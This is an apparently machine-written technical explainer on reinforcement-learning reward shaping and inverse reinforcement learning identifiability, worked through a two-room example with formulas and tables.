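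If every transition lies on some loop, a bonus that passes is always potential shaping, by the same rearrangement as before. A constant bonus c also passes, since every loop gives c/(1 − γ). It corresponds to a constant potential, which also shows why adding a constant to every reward is harmless in a task that never ends.

The test requires a total of zero round every loop only when there is no discounting, though people sometimes leave out that condition. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* corrects this, explaining that individual steps round a loop can carry positive shaping rewards but no policy can raise its return by looping. In the example, one lap from R earns −0.19, which is what the agent would earn by staying in R for the same two steps.

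In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner and colleagues explain the test by analogy with vector calculus. The potential is like the height of a landscape, and the shaping term is like the change in height along a path. A hiker's total climb depends only on where the walk starts and ends, and the same is true of the total shaping reward after accounting for discounting. They therefore call the shaping term a gradient. Their counterpart of curl, which measures circulation in a vector field, compares pairs of two-step routes with the same start and end. They call each pair a diamond.

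The two rooms have only four diamonds to check, one for each combination of start and end. From L back to L, staying twice earns no event bonus but going out and back earns 1, so this bonus fails. If any two transitions from the same state can be completed to a diamond, a bonus that passes every check is potential shaping. Some mazes don't meet this condition, and the loop test is safer for those.

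Jenner and colleagues also show how to split any reward into a potential-shaping part and a remainder. Of all the rewards that differ from the original only by shaping, the remainder has the smallest sum of squares. If we weight the four transitions equally, the remainder for the L-to-R bonus is about 0.25 for moving in either direction, −0.28 for staying in L and −0.22 for staying in R. With shaping removed, the bonus therefore rewards movement, although the designer meant to reward arriving in R.

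### Why shaping needs the next state

Suppose the original reward is R(s) and the designer wants the shaped reward to depend on the state alone too. If only expected return matters, we can average over next states, and the new reward R'(s) has to satisfy

```
R'(s) = R(s) − Φ(s) + γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) Φ(s')     for every action a
```

Nothing else in the equation depends on the action, so the sum can't either. For any two actions a and b in the same state,

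```
Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) Φ(s') = Σ_s' T(s'|s,b) Φ(s')
```

Shaping therefore keeps a reward state-only exactly when the expected potential of the next state is the same for every action. In the two rooms, the next state's potential is Φ(L) after staying in L and Φ(R) after moving, so the two potentials must be equal. Shaping then only shifts the reward by a constant, which offers no guidance.

Other environments allow a little more shaping. If a conveyor belt carries the agent along regardless of its actions, the potential can rise along the belt, provided that stepping onto the belt doesn't change the potential. Skalse and colleagues likewise observe that restricting the form of the reward limits potential shaping without eliminating it, and that how much remains possible depends on the structure of the environment. The same restriction matters when inferring a reward from behaviour, because shaping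 is one of the main sources of ambiguity.

A state-action reward can include any potential, but the dynamics are then part of the formula:

```
F̄(s,a) = γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) Φ(s') − Φ(s)
```

If the door sticks one time in five, the shaping reward for trying to leave L is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 instead of 0.9. For trying to leave R, it is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−0.1) = −0.82. The designer has to know how often the door sticks and recalculate the reward if that changes. The shaping rewards also cancel only on average, so an agent whose attempts to leave L keep failing collects 0.72 each time, although its potential never rises.

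The transition form needs only the two states the agent has just observed. The reward is 0.9 when the agent gets through the door and 0 when it doesn't, so the designer can use this form without knowing the dynamics.

A common mistake is to leave out γ and add Φ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward. With discounting, this equals the correct term plus (1 − γ)Φ(s'), an extra reward for arriving in states of high potential. In the two rooms, the agent receives an extra 0.1 each time it arrives in R or stays there. The extra reward is small when γ is close to 1, but it changes the task.

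### Rewarding a state for its prospects

A more serious mistake is to give the agent Φ(s) itself as a state-only reward. The agent then has a reason to stay in a promising state instead of going on to reach the goal. Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states in a row to show how bad the result can be.

The agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state, where it receives a reward of 0. Each attempt to leave has a small probability ε of taking it to an intermediate state, where it receives −1 per step. From there it can stay or move to the goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the ordinary state. The true objective is the average reward per step.

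With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves earns about 0.19 per step. Suppose the designer gives the intermediate state a reward of 1 instead of −1 because it is valuable. Always moving now earns about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1. The agent therefore stays there for good, and its average under the original reward is −1, the lowest possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that when M is large enough and ε small enough, mixing even a little value into the reward has this effect.

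A similar outcome occurred in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to cross a ladder to fetch a key. A reward function learned from human feedback gave high rewards for the top rung, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. The agent can return to the top rung any number of times but can complete the level only once.

Rewarding changes in Φ avoids the problem, even with the same Φ. If Φ is bounded, its undiscounted changes average out to zero per step over a long run under every policy, so waiting in a promising state adds no reward.

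### Potentials where a run stops

The telescoping sum leaves γ^N Φ(sN) when a run stops after N steps. The agent's choices affect both N and sN, so this term can change the best policy. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore chooses the wrong ending whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

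With discounting, even a single ending can cause trouble. Suppose the episode ends when the agent enters R, which pays 1 on arrival, and the designer sets Φ(L) = −3 and Φ(R) = −2. The potentials correctly rank R above L, but the agent does better to stay:

```
go to R:           1 + 0.9 · (−2) + 3        = 2.2
stay in L forever: (0.9 · (−3) + 3) / 0.1    = 3
```

Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the run stops. In the example, going to R then earns 1 + 0 + 3 = 4 and staying earns 3, so the difference is 1, as in the original task. A state where one run stops can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward for the last transition, but that doesn't work because the potential of the second-to-last state is then left over instead.

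Grześ also applies the rule to time limits. This is right if the learning algorithm treats the limit as a true ending, but wrong if it bootstraps from the last state, as Pardo and colleagues recommend when the limit is only a training convenience. If an agent stays in R with a reward of 1 per step and Φ(R) = 1, the state's value is 10 and its shaped value is 9. Bootstrapping with the usual potential gives the correct value, 1 − 0.1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9, but setting the final potential to zero gives 1 − 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The potential should be zero exactly where the algorithm gives the next state a value of zero.

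### Advice about actions

A designer may want to recommend an action instead of a state. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) extended potentials to state-action pairs for this purpose. In one version, the shaping term is

```
F = γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a)
```

where a' is the agent's next action. This term doesn't fit any of the three forms of reward, because even a transition reward doesn't depend on a'. The sum still telescopes, but what remains is −Φ(s0,a0), which depends on the agent's first choice.

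This can turn good advice into bad advice. Under the reward of 1 for being in R, an agent in L should move. Suppose the designer recommends moving by setting Φ(L, move) = 2 and all other potentials to 0. An agent that moves at once gets a shaped return of 9 − 2 = 7. One that waits a step and then moves gets 8.1 − 0 = 8.1. At the next step it faces the same comparison, so it again has a reason to wait.

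The solution, as *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains, is for the agent to pick the action with the highest sum of shaped value and potential. Here the sum is 7 + 2 = 9 for moving and 8.1 for waiting, so the agent moves. A designer who uses the shaped reward with an unmodified algorithm loses the guarantee.

A designer who can't change the algorithm can enlarge the state instead. In the four-state version of the two rooms, LR means that the agent has just moved from L to R. An ordinary potential of 2 on LR adds 1.8 to the reward for the move and subtracts 2 at the next step. The starting state's potential doesn't depend on what the agent does, so the original theorem applies.

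Researchers have also tried to convert arbitrary bonuses into potentials. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reviews these attempts. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that turns any reward on states and actions into a potential that depends on the state, the action and the time. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this conversion can change the optimal policy. Their own method gradually reduces the bonus's influence to zero, so the agent finishes training on the original reward.

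Some bonuses, such as a reward for novelty, depend on the agent's history. Whatever the potential depends on, the discounted sum of the terms γΦ_{t+1} − Φ_t telescopes, leaving only boundary terms. As before, the shaping can change the optimal policies only if the agent can influence these boundary terms. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) proves that a condition on them is sufficient to preserve the optimal policies, and uses it to convert almost any bonus into a potential that does so.

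### How much shaping helps

The guarantee covers what the agent should do, but how quickly it learns depends on the potential. Klassen describes the original experiments by Ng and colleagues, in which an agent crosses a grid and receives a reward of −1 per step. Each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. The potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the total reward still to come. In a harder version, the agent has to collect numbered flags in order, so the state also records its progress and the potential rises with each flag. Ng and colleagues report that such potentials substantially reduced learning time.

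Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, in simple algorithms, an agent with potential shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping whose initial estimates are higher by Φ(s). In the two rooms, the designer could get the same effect by starting the estimates at 0 for actions in L and 1 for actions in R. Shaping therefore acts like a choice of initial estimates, which experience can correct if the potential is wrong.

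The overall level of the potential also affects learning, but not the task. If we add 10 to both potentials in the two rooms, all four shaping terms become negative, and even moving from L to R earns −0.1. By Wiewiora's result, this is like starting with very optimistic estimates, which encourages the agent to try everything. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies how to structure potentials to guide exploration well.

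Because a poor potential can't change the task, designers can take potentials from unreliable sources. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a vision-language model, a system that interprets images and text, to estimate how close a state is to the goal. The potential can improve during training without biasing the agent towards the wrong policy. For the terms to cancel, the value the program subtracts for a state has to be the same one it added a step earlier, even if the model's estimate has since changed. The potential also has to be zero at the end of an episode.

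On complex systems, the gain in speed may be modest. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential shaping with ordinary shaping rewards on a humanoid robot and found only marginal benefits in how fast training converged. However, the potential-based terms were much more robust to scaling, as one would expect from the theorem, since doubling Φ cannot change the best policy but doubling an ordinary bonus can. For a designer tuning several bonuses at once, this robustness may matter more than speed.

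## What behaviour reveals about each form of reward

Potential shaping changes a reward without changing which policies are best. This is convenient for designers but a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an agent's behaviour. If two rewards produce the same behaviour, we can't tell them apart by observing it, however much data we collect.

Economists study nearly the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields. Economists mainly want to predict how people would respond to a change such as a lower car tax, while machine-learning researchers mainly want to train agents from demonstrations. In the largest application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips.

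Behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined in a state-action reward, and many more in a transition reward. It often determines a state-only reward up to a constant, but some behaviour doesn't fit any state-only reward.

### Why knowing the policy is not enough

An optimal agent's behaviour shows which actions are best, but not how much better they are than the alternatives. Suppose an observer knows the dynamics of the two rooms, the discount factor and that the agent always goes to R and stays there. A reward of 1 for being in R explains this behaviour, but so does a reward of 1,000, or a penalty for staying in L and for leaving R.

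An agent that sometimes takes worse actions is more informative, because the frequency of an action shows how much worse it is. Most of the theory therefore assumes an entropy-regularised agent, which earns a bonus for randomness (entropy) on top of its reward. Its policy is

```
π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / λ )

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) V(s')
V(s)   = λ log Σ_a exp( Q(s,a)/λ )
```

Here λ is the weight on randomness, Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the value of the state, including future bonuses. If one action's Q is higher than another's by λ, the agent takes the first action about 2.7 times as often.

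In the economists' model, the agent always picks the best option, but its choices look random because they also depend on private circumstances that the observer can't see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that this model produces the same behaviour as one in which the agent is random on purpose, when the private circumstances follow a standard distribution. Results about either model therefore also apply to the other.

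### State-action rewards: one for every value function

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all the state-action rewards that explain a given policy. According to their Theorem 1, an observer can choose any function v of the states, and exactly one reward then has v as its value function and the observed policy as its optimal policy:

```
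R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) v(s')
```

This formula is the policy equation rearranged, so no other reward can work. To check that this reward works, we can substitute it into the equation for V, with v in place of V. The next-state terms cancel, leaving v(s) + λ log Σ_a π(a|s). The probabilities add up to 1, so the logarithm is 0 and the result is v(s). Like the Bellman equation, the equation for V has only one solution when γ is below 1, so v is the value function.

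Suppose the agent in the two rooms heads for R nine times out of ten from either room, and that λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. The table shows the matching rewards for three choices of v, all with v(L) = 0.

| Action | v(R) = 0 | v(R) = 2.44 | v(R) = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in L | −2.30 | −2.30 | −2.30 |
| Move in L | −0.11 | −2.30 | −4.61 |
| Stay in R | −0.11 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Move in R | −2.30 | 0.14 | 2.70 |

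All three rewards produce exactly the same behaviour. The first favours the actions that lead to R. The second depends only on the room and is 2.44 higher in R. The third gives the agent more for leaving R than for staying, but the agent still stays nine times out of ten because it would lose 4.61 by coming back.

A state-action reward has |S||A| numbers, but a policy has only |A| − 1 independent probabilities per state, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. This leaves |S| numbers in the reward free. With 4 states and 3 actions, the observer has 8 independent probabilities and 12 unknowns, so 4 numbers remain free.

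The free numbers correspond to potential shaping. Two columns in the table differ by v(s) minus the discounted expected v of the next state, which is the averaged shaping term with Φ = −v. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that the policy depends only on differences between the Q-values of actions in the same state. Shaping shifts all the Q-values in a state by the same amount, so it leaves the policy unchanged.

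### Separating reward from future value

The observer can't tell whether the agent favours an action for its immediate reward or for where it leads, but can find out by watching a second agent with the same reward and a different discount factor. If the second agent's discount factor is 0, it considers only the immediate reward. In room L, it then moves to R with probability 0.9 under the first reward in the table, 0.5 under the second and 0.09 under the third.

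Theorem 2 of Cao and colleagues generalises this. The observer sees two agents with the same state-action reward but different discount factors or dynamics. Cao and colleagues call the two environments value-distinguishing if the equations

```
w1(s) − γ1 Σ_s' T1(s'|s,a) w1(s') = w2(s) − γ2 Σ_s' T2(s'|s,a) w2(s')     for all s and a
```

hold only when w1 or w2 is the same in every state. In that case, either no reward fits both agents or the fitting reward is unique up to a constant. The constant always stays open, since it affects neither policy.

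For the two rooms, any two different discount factors are enough. Seeing the agent once with a normal door and once with a door that sticks one time in five is also enough. But a barely sufficient change may be useless in practice. If the door sticks one time in a thousand, the two policies are almost the same, so small errors in estimating them become large errors in the reward. Cao and colleagues recommend checking how sensitive the equations are to such errors.

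If the observer has only one agent in one environment, an assumption has to replace the missing data. Economists often assume that they know the reward of one "anchor" action in every state, an approach that Kang traces to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). This fixes |S| numbers, exactly as many as the data left undetermined. But the inferred reward depends heavily on the assumption. If we assume that staying earns 0 in both rooms, the reward for moving becomes about 22 in L and −22 in R. Under the state-only reward in the table, the agent earns an extra 2.44 for every step it spends in R. The anchored reward assigns the discounted total of those later rewards to a single move.

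Other papers openly choose one reward by convention. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* uses the logarithm of the policy as the representative reward (the first column of the table). *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chooses a least-squares solution, weighted by how often the expert visits each state and action. These conventions give researchers a definite quantity to estimate, but that quantity need not be the agent's true reward.

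### Transition rewards: redistribution between outcomes

Transition rewards have all the freedom of state-action rewards and a further kind that Skalse and colleagues call S'-redistribution. This is any change to the reward that keeps its expected value for each state-action pair:

```
Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) R1(s,a,s') = Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) R2(s,a,s')     for all s and a
```

For the door that sticks one time in five, the following rewards for trying to leave room L all average 0.8 per attempt:

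| Reward for getting through | Reward for getting stuck | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 0 = 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.8 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.8 · 0 + 0.2 · 4 = 0.8 |

The agent behaves identically under all three rewards, although the last one rewards only failure. The agent chooses whether to try the door but can't control whether it sticks, so its choices reveal only the average reward for trying. Rewards for impossible transitions, such as choosing to stay in L and ending up in R, can take any value without affecting behaviour.

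With 4 states and 3 actions, a transition reward has 48 values. The policy has only 8 independent probabilities, so knowing it leaves 40 degrees of freedom in the reward, 36 from redistribution and 4 from shaping. Skalse and colleagues prove that there are no others for an entropy-regularised agent. Knowing the agent's exact Q-values would remove the 4 from shaping but none of the 36 from redistribution.

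Cao and colleagues work with state-action rewards and note that, for a fixed decision process, R(s,a,s') can be replaced by its average over next states. The average is enough to explain behaviour in that environment, but it hides most of what the observer doesn't know about the transition reward. Averaging also limits their Theorem 2, which requires the two agents to share a state-action reward. Agents with the same transition reward but different doors have different average rewards, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. It does apply to agents with the same door and different discount factors, but it recovers only the averages.

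A similar problem arises in games, where a player's reward can depend on what the opponent does. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies a follower who responds to a leader's mixed strategy. The follower's choices reveal only its reward averaged over the leader's actions, up to a constant. It can therefore be impossible to recover the exact reward from one fixed pair of policies, so the paper's goal is instead to find a reward that preserves the follower's responses.

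None of this matters if the observer only wants to rank policies in the same environment. Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ by shaping, S'-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. An entropy-regularised agent's behaviour therefore reveals the full ranking without determining most of the 48 numbers, which start to matter when the dynamics change.

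### State-only rewards: behaviour that doesn't fit

For a state-only reward, Theorem 1 has to give the same number for every action in a state. Theorem 5 of Cao and colleagues turns this into a test. A state-only reward explains the policy if and only if some function v satisfies

```
λ [ log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) ] = γ Σ_s' [ T(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,b) ] v(s')
```

for every state s and every pair of actions a and b. An action can be more probable than another only because it leads to better states, and by an amount that matches v. The earlier test for optimal agents required the acceptable actions to have the highest expected v. This test is stricter, because v has to account for the exact probabilities.

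In the two rooms, a policy passes exactly when the agent is equally likely to head for R from either room. The agent in the earlier table heads for R with probability 0.9 from both, so it passes. An agent that moves with probability 0.9 in both rooms would need v(R) to be both 2.44 above v(L) and 2.44 below it, so it fails for the same reason as "always move".

The earlier argument about the patrolling robot also applies here. If the agent can always stay put and its moves always succeed, the log-odds of taking the next step of a loop instead of staying must sum to zero around the loop. A robot that is more likely at every stop to move on than to stay therefore violates this condition.

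If the agent has at least two actions in every state, some policies fail the test, because it imposes at least |S| independent conditions on the probabilities and v has only |S| − 1 useful degrees of freedom (adding a constant to v has no effect). Inferring a state-only reward therefore also tests whether the reward has that form. The observer doesn't need to know γ or λ for this test, as long as γ isn't 0, because rescaling v absorbs both.

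Failure shows that no state-only reward fits, provided that the states, the dynamics and the model of the agent are right. Passing is weaker evidence. The agent that heads for R nine times out of ten passes, but its true reward could be any column of the table. If an observer chooses a state-only reward for convenience, the data will appear to give a definite answer, but much of that answer will come from the choice of form. Skalse and colleagues similarly argue that restricting the reward's inputs reduces ambiguity, but amounts to assuming that the true reward doesn't depend on the inputs left out.

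Real data rarely satisfy the equations exactly. Suppose the agent heads for R 90% of the time from L and 80% of the time from R. Cao and colleagues suggest a least-squares solution, which here puts v(R) about 1.99 above v(L). Theorem 1 then gives a reward that depends mostly on the room but is about 0.41 higher for moving than for staying. With a few dozen observations, that difference could be noise, but with many thousands it would suggest that the agent likes to move.

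The inferred reward also depends on the observer's model of the agent. An observer who wrongly believes that γ is 0.5 instead of 0.9 would infer that the reward in R is 4.39 higher than in L, instead of 2.44 higher. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that people often don't discount at a constant rate and are often sensitive to risk, while the standard models assume a constant discount rate and no sensitivity to risk.

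### When a state-only reward is unique

If a policy passes the test, Corollary 3 of Cao and colleagues shows that the state-only reward is unique up to a constant if and only if every function u whose expected value at the next state is the same for all actions, in every state, is constant. If a non-constant function has this property, adding it to v changes the reward but still satisfies the equations. The previous section showed that shaping keeps a reward state-only under the same condition, so the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if no non-constant function allows such shaping.

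Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) had earlier proposed a simpler condition in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. Dynamics are decomposable if all states are linked. Their Theorem 5.1 assumes decomposable dynamics and a true reward that depends only on the state. It states that if a learned state-only reward produces the same optimal policy as the true reward, then the two rewards are equal up to a constant, and the learned one gives the right policy under any other dynamics.

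The theorem fails for some random dynamics. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two rooms the agent goes to next, whatever it does. Each room can lead to both, so the rooms are linked. But the agent's actions don't affect where it goes, so under any state-only reward it picks both actions equally often. A reward of 1 for being in R, a reward of 1 for being in L and a reward of 0 everywhere all produce this behaviour. If the agent regained control of its movements, the first would send it to R and the second to L.

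If two state-only rewards produce the same policy, their difference is a shaping term that doesn't depend on the action, so the expected potential of the next state must be the same for every action. In their proof, Fu and colleagues mistakenly conclude from this that all possible next states must have the same potential. This follows if each action leads to a single state, but not if the outcomes are random. In the coin toss, every action gives the same expected potential even when the two possible next states have different potentials.

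Even when the agent has some influence over where it goes, its behaviour doesn't always fully reveal the reward. Suppose there are three rooms, X, Y and Z. From any of them, one button leads to X and another leads to Y or Z with equal probability. All three rooms are linked and the agent's choice matters, but raising the reward in Y by 1 and lowering the reward in Z by 1 doesn't change its behaviour.

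Cao and colleagues note that an agent with only one action is a counterexample, and they correct the result in their Corollary 4. Linked states are both necessary and sufficient if transitions are deterministic. The same holds for random transitions if each state has as many actions with linearly independent next-state probabilities as it has possible next states. The three-room example fails this condition because the agent has two such actions but three possible next states. The two rooms with a sticking door meet it because staying and trying to move give independent probabilities for two possible next states.

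The states must be linked because some environments run in a fixed cycle. Suppose day and night states alternate whatever the agent does. With γ = 0.9, raising every day reward by 0.9 and lowering every night reward by 1 changes all returns from a given starting state by the same amount, so behaviour can't reveal the change.

A reward can be unique even when Corollary 4's condition on the number of actions fails. Fu and colleagues tested their algorithm on random environments with 16 states and only 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere. The version that learned a state-only reward recovered the true one, while the version that learned a state-action reward found a shaped one. Corollary 3 explains why the state-only version succeeded. Four actions in one state can't separate 16 next states, but the random transition probabilities differ from state to state, and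 the 48 resulting equations together leave only a constant free.

### What a deadline reveals

A known deadline can replace a second discount factor in identifying an agent's reward. At the last step, the agent considers only the immediate reward, as it would with a discount factor of 0. Under the three rewards in the earlier table, it would therefore move from L with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.09. Its choices one step earlier show how it compares the two rooms. In this two-room example, the last two decisions are enough to recover a state-action reward up to a constant, if the reward is the same at both steps and the agent earns nothing after the deadline.

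In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) distinguish two levels of identifiability in this setting when the dynamics are deterministic. A reward is weakly identifiable if behaviour reveals the differences in return between runs from the same start. It is strongly identifiable if behaviour reveals the reward of every state-action pair, up to a constant shared by all pairs.

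Weak identifiability always holds in the deterministic model with a fixed starting state. The probability of each run is proportional to the exponential of its return, so the ratio of two runs' probabilities determines the difference between their returns. To recover individual rewards from returns, the observer has to solve a system of linear equations, one per run, which requires a sufficiently varied set of runs.

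Kim and colleagues show that if every state-action pair can eventually lead to every other, the runs are varied enough, for a long enough horizon, exactly when the environment is aperiodic. This means that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop. An environment that always alternates between day and night states is periodic, since every loop has an even length. A single state where the agent can stay put makes the environment aperiodic, because it creates a loop of length 1. Kim and colleagues therefore advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values in a maze to let it stay still if it chooses. Their program for checking aperiodicity takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions.

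Random dynamics can prevent even weak identifiability. Kim and colleagues show this with an environment like the coin toss, in which every state is equally likely to come next whatever the agent does. They use it to correct the common belief that the formula for the probability of a run also holds in random environments. Cao and colleagues extend the positive result to random dynamics, again provided that each state has enough independent actions.

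A deadline no longer helps if the reward can change from step to step, because the observer can then choose a separate value function for each step before the end, as Cao and colleagues show. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to continuous states and actions, where behaviour fixes the reward only up to shaping and changes to situations that the agent never encounters. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (2025) narrows the possibilities by assuming, for example, that the reward changes as few times as possible, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding such a reward. This assumption is reasonable for a driver who has one goal before lunch and another afterwards, but the data can't confirm it.

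### What comparisons reveal

People can also judge behaviour instead of demonstrating it, for example by choosing the better of two recorded runs. In the usual model, they prefer run A to run B with probability

```
1 / ( 1 + exp( −β (G_A − G_B) ) )
```

where G is a run's return and β measures how consistent the choices are. Skalse and colleagues work out what each kind of data leaves open for a transition reward. The table leaves aside transitions that can't occur in the data.

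| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Policy of an optimal agent | State values, and how bad the wrong actions are |
| Policy of an entropy-regularised agent | Shaping and S'-redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with equal potentials in all starting states |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of runs | Nothing |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least the scale, and sometimes much more |

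Comparisons remove the ambiguity caused by S'-redistribution because they can separate chance outcomes. Suppose people compare an attempt that got through the sticking door with one that got stuck, and β = 1. They prefer the attempt that got through 73% of the time if getting through earns 1 and getting stuck earns 0, 50% of the time if both earn 0.8, and 2% of the time if getting through earns 0 and getting stuck earns 4. The agent behaves the same way in all three cases.

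The claim that noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward exactly depends on an unusual comparison between a single transition and an empty fragment, whose return is 0. This comparison reveals the transition's reward directly. If all fragments have the same length, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the choices, but that constant can matter when episodes end at different times, as the section on timing showed.

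Noise in people's choices makes the comparisons more informative. If people always choose the run with the higher return, the observer learns only how the runs rank. Suppose each run lasts one step, and the agent can take a guaranteed reward of 1 or an even chance of 3 or 0. The gamble is better because it averages 1.5. If the top reward were 1.5 instead of 3, the guaranteed reward would be better, but people would still rank the three outcomes in the same order. Noisy choices would reveal the difference, because people would choose 3 over 1 more consistently than 1.5 over 1. Asking people to choose between gambles would also reveal it.

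These results assume that people judge runs by their return. They may instead judge by regret, which is how far the agent's choices fall short of the best available ones. According to *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), which cites Knox and colleagues, the regret model has better identifiability properties. An action's shortfall can't reveal shaping or S'-redistribution, because neither affects it. However, neither changes the ranking of policies in the same environment, whereas an unknown constant can if episodes end at different times.

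The noise level can itself be unknown. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers reward models for text in which each response has its own average reward and noise level. Pairwise choices can't determine both, because doubling all the averages and all the noise levels leaves every choice probability unchanged. The paper therefore also collects the probability that each response exceeds each of two fixed quality thresholds. If a response exceeds a threshold of 0 about 84% of the time and a threshold of 1 half the time, its reward has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

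## Rewards that must work when the environment changes

Designers often use a reward outside the environment in which they wrote or learned it. They may train a robot in a simulator with slightly wrong friction, or keep a reward after a building's layout changes. Two rewards that rank all policies identically in the first environment can produce different behaviour in the second.

### When the odds change

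Suppose an agent acts once, and reaching a goal is worth 10. Action A reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and action B with probability 0.3. The designer can use a transition reward of 10 for reaching the goal, or average rewards of 8 for A and 3 for B. Then the probabilities change to 0.1 for A and 0.6 for B.

| | Transition reward: A | Transition reward: B | Averaged reward: A | Averaged reward: B |
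|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original odds | 8 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| New odds | 1 | 6 | 8 | 3 |

The agent now switches to B under the transition reward. Under the averaged reward it still picks A, so it reaches the goal one time in ten instead of six.

The averaged reward fails because it was calculated from the old dynamics. A designer who has kept the transition reward and knows the new odds can recalculate the average. An agent that keeps learning from the transition reward adjusts automatically, because it averages over the outcomes it now experiences. The problem arises when a designer stores the averages as the reward, for example in a reward model that takes only the state and the action. Even then, the agent makes the right choice as long as A remains more likely to succeed than B.

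The error can be larger when the agent acts repeatedly. In the two rooms with a door that sticks one time in five, each attempt to pass from L to R earns an averaged reward of 0.8. If the door jams shut, an agent in L can push at every step and collect 0.8 each time, for a return of 8. With the working door, its best return from L is about 4.3, because after each success it must go back before trying again. The jam therefore nearly doubles the agent's return, although under the original transition reward the agent would get nothing.

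### Rewards that prescribe actions

A designer can make the same mistake without calculating averages. Suppose a robot works in a corridor of five squares, numbered from left to right. Reaching the charger in square 5 earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. To help the robot, the designer subtracts 1 for each step to the left, away from the charger.

Someone then moves the charger to square 1. A robot in square 3 must now take two steps left to reach it, which gives a return of −1 + 0.9 · (−1 + 1) = −1. Standing still returns 0, so the robot never recharges. The reward for reaching the charger would have to be more than about 2.1 to outweigh the penalties.

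Potential shaping avoids this problem, even if the potential is out of date. Suppose the designer had instead set Φ to minus the distance from square 5, with a potential of zero when the run ends. After the move, the shaped returns from square 3 are:

```
go to the new charger:  (0.9 · (−3) + 2) + 0.9 · (0 + 3 + 1)  = 2.9
stand still forever:    (0.9 · (−2) + 2) / (1 − 0.9)          = 2
```

The difference is 0.9, the same as without shaping. The old potential may slow learning, but it can't make standing still the better choice. This guarantee requires the shaping term to be written as a reward on transitions. Fu and colleagues point out that a shaping term written as a state-action reward may no longer be valid shaping when the dynamics change.

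A state-only reward can also fail when the environment changes. If the reward is 1 for being in square 5, the robot will go to an empty square after the charger moves. A reward of 1 for charging works in both layouts, but only if the state records whether the robot is charging. Moving the charger then changes which square leads to the charging state, but the reward can stay the same.

### One reward for several environments

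If the designer can list the possible environments, the linear program from the second section still works. Proposition 4.6 of Abel and colleagues covers any finite set of environments with the same states and actions. The designer writes down the inequalities for each environment and solves them all together:

```
Σ_s,a R(s,a) · ( ρ1,i(s,a) − ρ2,i(s,a) ) ≥ ε     for every environment i
```

Here ρ1,i and ρ2,i are the occupancies of policies 1 and 2 in environment i. The program finds a reward that expresses the task in every environment, or shows that none exists, and it still runs in polynomial time.

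Transition rewards need a separate program only when there are several environments, because each environment averages a transition reward differently. That program has one unknown, R(s,a,s'), for each transition. For a given policy and environment, the coefficient of R(s,a,s') is ρ(s,a) · T(s'|s,a).

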